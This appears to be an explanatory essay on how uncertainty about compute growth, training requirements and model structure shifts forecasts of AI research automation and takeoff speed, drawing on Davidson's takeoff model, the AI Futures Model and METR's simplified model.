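Neither growth in chip production nor growth in chip efficiency is in the top seven, but compute plays an indirect role in the first, which is how hard advanced AI is to train. If it is easy to train, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can speed up by raising that share. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that the remaining room for growth would shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about 0.7 OOM a year while the share was rising and about 0.4 afterwards. The difficulty of training advanced AI therefore also determines how much of the takeoff happens after the share stops rising.

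Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with all the parameters varying. For each parameter, half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Fast growth in one kind of AI investment usually came with fast growth in the others, and low training requirements came with faster investment. Davidson suspected that these correlations were too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common. But the simulation gave no weight to values outside the chosen ranges.

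A second set of simulations lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, measured with 2020 algorithms.

| Result | Median requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 10^36 | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| | 10^31 | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |
| Length of takeoff | 10^36 | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
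| | 10^31 | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

Cutting the requirement by 5 OOMs brought the median date forward by about ten years and the 90th percentile forward by more than 45 years. The second shift is larger because growth is slower in the later decades, when developers can no longer raise spending quickly.

The simulation also shows a dependence between the training requirement and the gap between partial and full automation, which one-at-a-time testing would miss. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. These combinations usually had a low training requirement and a wide gap, so discarding them lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff by about a year.

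### Which models could vary the compute inputs separately

None of these rankings varies capex, factory output, chip efficiency and electricity one at a time, and the models behind them would need changes to do so. The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model each use a single compute path, and GATE has no separate limits on power or wafers. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has separate inputs, but it predicts chips, not the date when AI automates research.

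The Full Takeoff Model divides compute into dollars spent and operations per dollar. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes the "bold assumption" that more dollars means only more chips and more operations per dollar means only better chips, so the price of a chip stays constant. Davidson set aside price rises caused by demand, and suspected that the assumption overstated the role of chip quantity and understated that of chip quality. The model also doesn't distinguish AI chips from other processors, which Davidson considered a weakness. It therefore has no separate input for a shift of wafers from phones to AI, the largest source of uncertainty in the chip supply estimates for 2030.

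Those supply estimates allow a rough version of the missing analysis for one part of the chain. Moving from the lowest to the highest value tried changes compute production in 2030 by a factor of 3 for AI's share of leading-edge wafers, 1.8 for performance per area and 1.6 for factory capacity. If the errors are independent and the three ranges are equally likely to contain the truth, AI's share of wafers accounts for about 68% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, performance per area for 20% and capacity for 12%. Most of the chip-side uncertainty is then about how much wafer capacity phone makers and other customers give up, which depends more on prices and TSMC's choices than on engineering. Uncertainty about money and power would add to the total, and money would also affect the share of wafers that AI companies can win.

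### Near and distant milestones

A forecaster can compare uncertainty about compute growth with uncertainty about the compute a milestone needs by converting both into OOMs of effective compute. Let the standard deviation be 1.5 OOMs for the requirement and 0.1 OOM a year for growth. After T years, an error in the growth rate has accumulated to 0.1 × T, so

variance = 1.5² + (0.1 × T)²

At four years the total is 2.25 + 0.16 = 2.41, and growth accounts for about 7% of it. At ten years the total is 2.25 + 1.00 = 3.25, and growth accounts for 31%. The two terms are equal at 15 years.

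Both numbers are round but realistic. The record of other fast-improving technologies suggests that a forecast of chip output is typically off by 2.6× after four years, or about 0.1 OOM a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times as much effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold, so for the requirement, the thresholds of 1 and 130 years of work are about 4.7 OOMs of effective compute apart. If the two thresholds mark a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about 1.4 OOMs.

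The calculation leaves out the effect of compute on software progress. Suppose compute normally adds 0.60 OOM a year and software 0.50. If software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, an error of 0.1 OOM a year in compute growth becomes an error of 0.18 OOM a year in effective compute growth.

| Years to the milestone | Growth's share of the variance if software is unaffected | If software slows in proportion |
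|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 4 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 31% | 60% |
| 15 | 50% | 77% |

For a milestone four years away, knowing compute growth exactly would reduce the forecast's standard deviation by only about 3% in the first case and 10% in the second. At ten years, the reductions are 17% and 37%. Someone forecasting a 2028 milestone should therefore work mostly on what the milestone requires, while someone forecasting a 2036 milestone should give as much attention to factory plans and power supplies.

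For the same reason, uncertainty about compute affects the late end of any single forecast more than its median.

These shares assume that the growth error is the same every year, as it would be if a forecaster had misjudged a factory limit, and that knowledge of the requirement does not improve. If the growth errors were independent from year to year, their variance would grow with T instead of T², and compute growth would account for only 4% at ten years. If better evidence halved the uncertainty about the requirement to 0.75 OOM, the share due to compute growth would rise to 22% at four years and 64% at ten, even if software uncertainty stayed the same.

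### When the model itself is uncertain

Although Monte Carlo simulations vary only the numbers in a model, changing its equations has often moved forecasts just as far. When Davidson gave the Full Takeoff Model the same distribution of training requirements that Cotra had used in *Biological Anchors*, its median date was 2043 instead of 2053, a shift about as large as the one from the 5-OOM cut in the requirement. Davidson estimated the effect of AI's help with research and economic growth before full automation at about six years, and the effect of faster growth in spending on training runs at about two.

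Another choice was whether to account for thinking time. A developer can sometimes make up for a smaller training run by having the trained AI generate many answers and pick the best. Including this in the takeoff model moved Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier.

Some modeling choices are harder to notice. The Full Takeoff Model calculates the compute requirement for each level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for automating all tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% of tasks. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the model always sets the gap between 1% and 20% at half the gap between 20% and 100%, although Davidson's best guess was that the two were about equal or that the earlier one was larger. The smaller value let him try wider gaps without implying that existing AI could already do a good deal of paid work.

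Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than previously thought, but doesn't change the estimate for the easiest fifth. Oddly, this rule then lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by about a factor of 10. Investors in the model start responding to AI once it can automate 6% of tasks, so they respond about two and a half years earlier. When a critic rewrote this part of the code to keep the early requirements fixed, the shift disappeared. Someone who only adjusted the model's inputs couldn't discover that the rule caused the shift.

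*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that rebuilding the *AI 2027* timelines model delayed the forecast date of full coding automation by three to five years, and that the rebuild changed the forecasters' views more than the new evidence since April 2025 did.

### From task length to coding speed-up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed how its model estimates the effective compute that AC requires. The December version extrapolated the time horizon trend to a threshold. The new version gives the most weight to coding speed-up, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers, and less to revenue and the time horizon. The project made the change because it was unclear what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because forecasters disagreed about the trend's shape.

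Simply extrapolating Kokotajlo's estimates of the speed-up puts AC 21 months away. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None (2× today, gain above normal speed doubling every 5 months, threshold of 20×) | 21 |
| Threshold of 32×, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 |
| Present speed-up of 4×, the average in Anthropic's April survey | 13 |
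| Present speed-up of 1.04×, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |

The choice of threshold now shifts the forecast by only four months, whereas the range of time horizons shifts it by almost three years at the same 5-month doubling time. The uncertainty has moved to the start of the trend, where plausible values of today's speed-up give dates more than two and a half years apart. This is an improvement because researchers can measure how much AI helps programmers today but can't observe an AC before it exists. However, the existing measurements are poor. The lower bound comes from a METR study that programmers were less likely to join if they expected AI to help them, and engineers surveyed about AI tend to overestimate how much it helps.

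In the August version, software improvements also take effect only when the developer trains with them, as in the flow formula for a tenfold compute cut. Previously, they improved capability at once. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. No parameter setting in the December model represented this delay, so its simulations included too many very fast takeoffs however widely the parameters varied. The project warned that there may be similar omissions it hasn't thought of.

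### How much uncertainty lies outside the model

Forecasters usually widen or shift their simulated results to allow for what the model leaves out, and the size of the adjustment is a rough measure of how much uncertainty they see outside the model. Davidson's simulations gave a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the length of takeoff, which Davidson widened to 0.3 to 20 years. Part of the widening allowed for a sudden jump in capability, which Davidson considered about 6% likely, and part allowed for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks.

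On a logarithmic scale, the personal range is about one and a half times as wide as the simulated one. If both are roughly normal on that scale, the parameters account for a little over 40% of the variance. That fraction is only indicative, because it depends on one person's judgement, which Davidson described as "massively in flux". Lifland adjusted the December 2025 model by a similar amount, but in one direction. The middle simulation took five years to get from AC to superintelligence, while Lifland's own median was shorter, at two years.

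The best evidence against giving model choice this much weight is that METR got results close to the AI Futures Model's with only 8 parameters, and concluded that the larger model's findings were fairly robust to simplification. But the two models share the law of software progress, the idea that effective compute determines automation, and nearly the same compute path after 2030. Their agreement is good evidence that the extra detail has little effect on the date, but it doesn't test the assumptions they share, including how compute grows.

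### What to check in a forecast

The table lists what to check in a forecast of when AI will automate research, ordered by the largest effect each item has had in the published models or in calculations with their equations.

| What to check | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Whether the capability trend speeds up, and what evidence supports that | One parameter could move the AC from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model |
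| How much effective compute the milestone requires | 10 years for a difference of 5 OOMs in the Full Takeoff Model |
| Which mechanisms the model includes | 10 years between *Biological Anchors* and the Full Takeoff Model; 3 to 5 years when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model |
| How fast compute grows, and when growth slows | About 4 years for a milestone in the early 2030s; 3 months for Kokotajlo's 2028 date |
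| Whether software progress slows along with compute | 1.6 years for a milestone 4 OOMs away |

Which sources of uncertainty matter most depends on how far away the milestone is. For a milestone more than about ten years away, compute growth and its effect on software rank higher, and it is also worth checking whether the simulation allows money, chips and power to fall short at the same time.

Uncertainty about takeoff speed comes mainly from how fast AI's research taste will improve relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find, then from how much research slows when experiment compute is scarce, and then from the compute forecast. If takeoff lasts less than about three years, the important part of the compute forecast is the number of chips at the start. The growth rate matters only in longer takeoffs.
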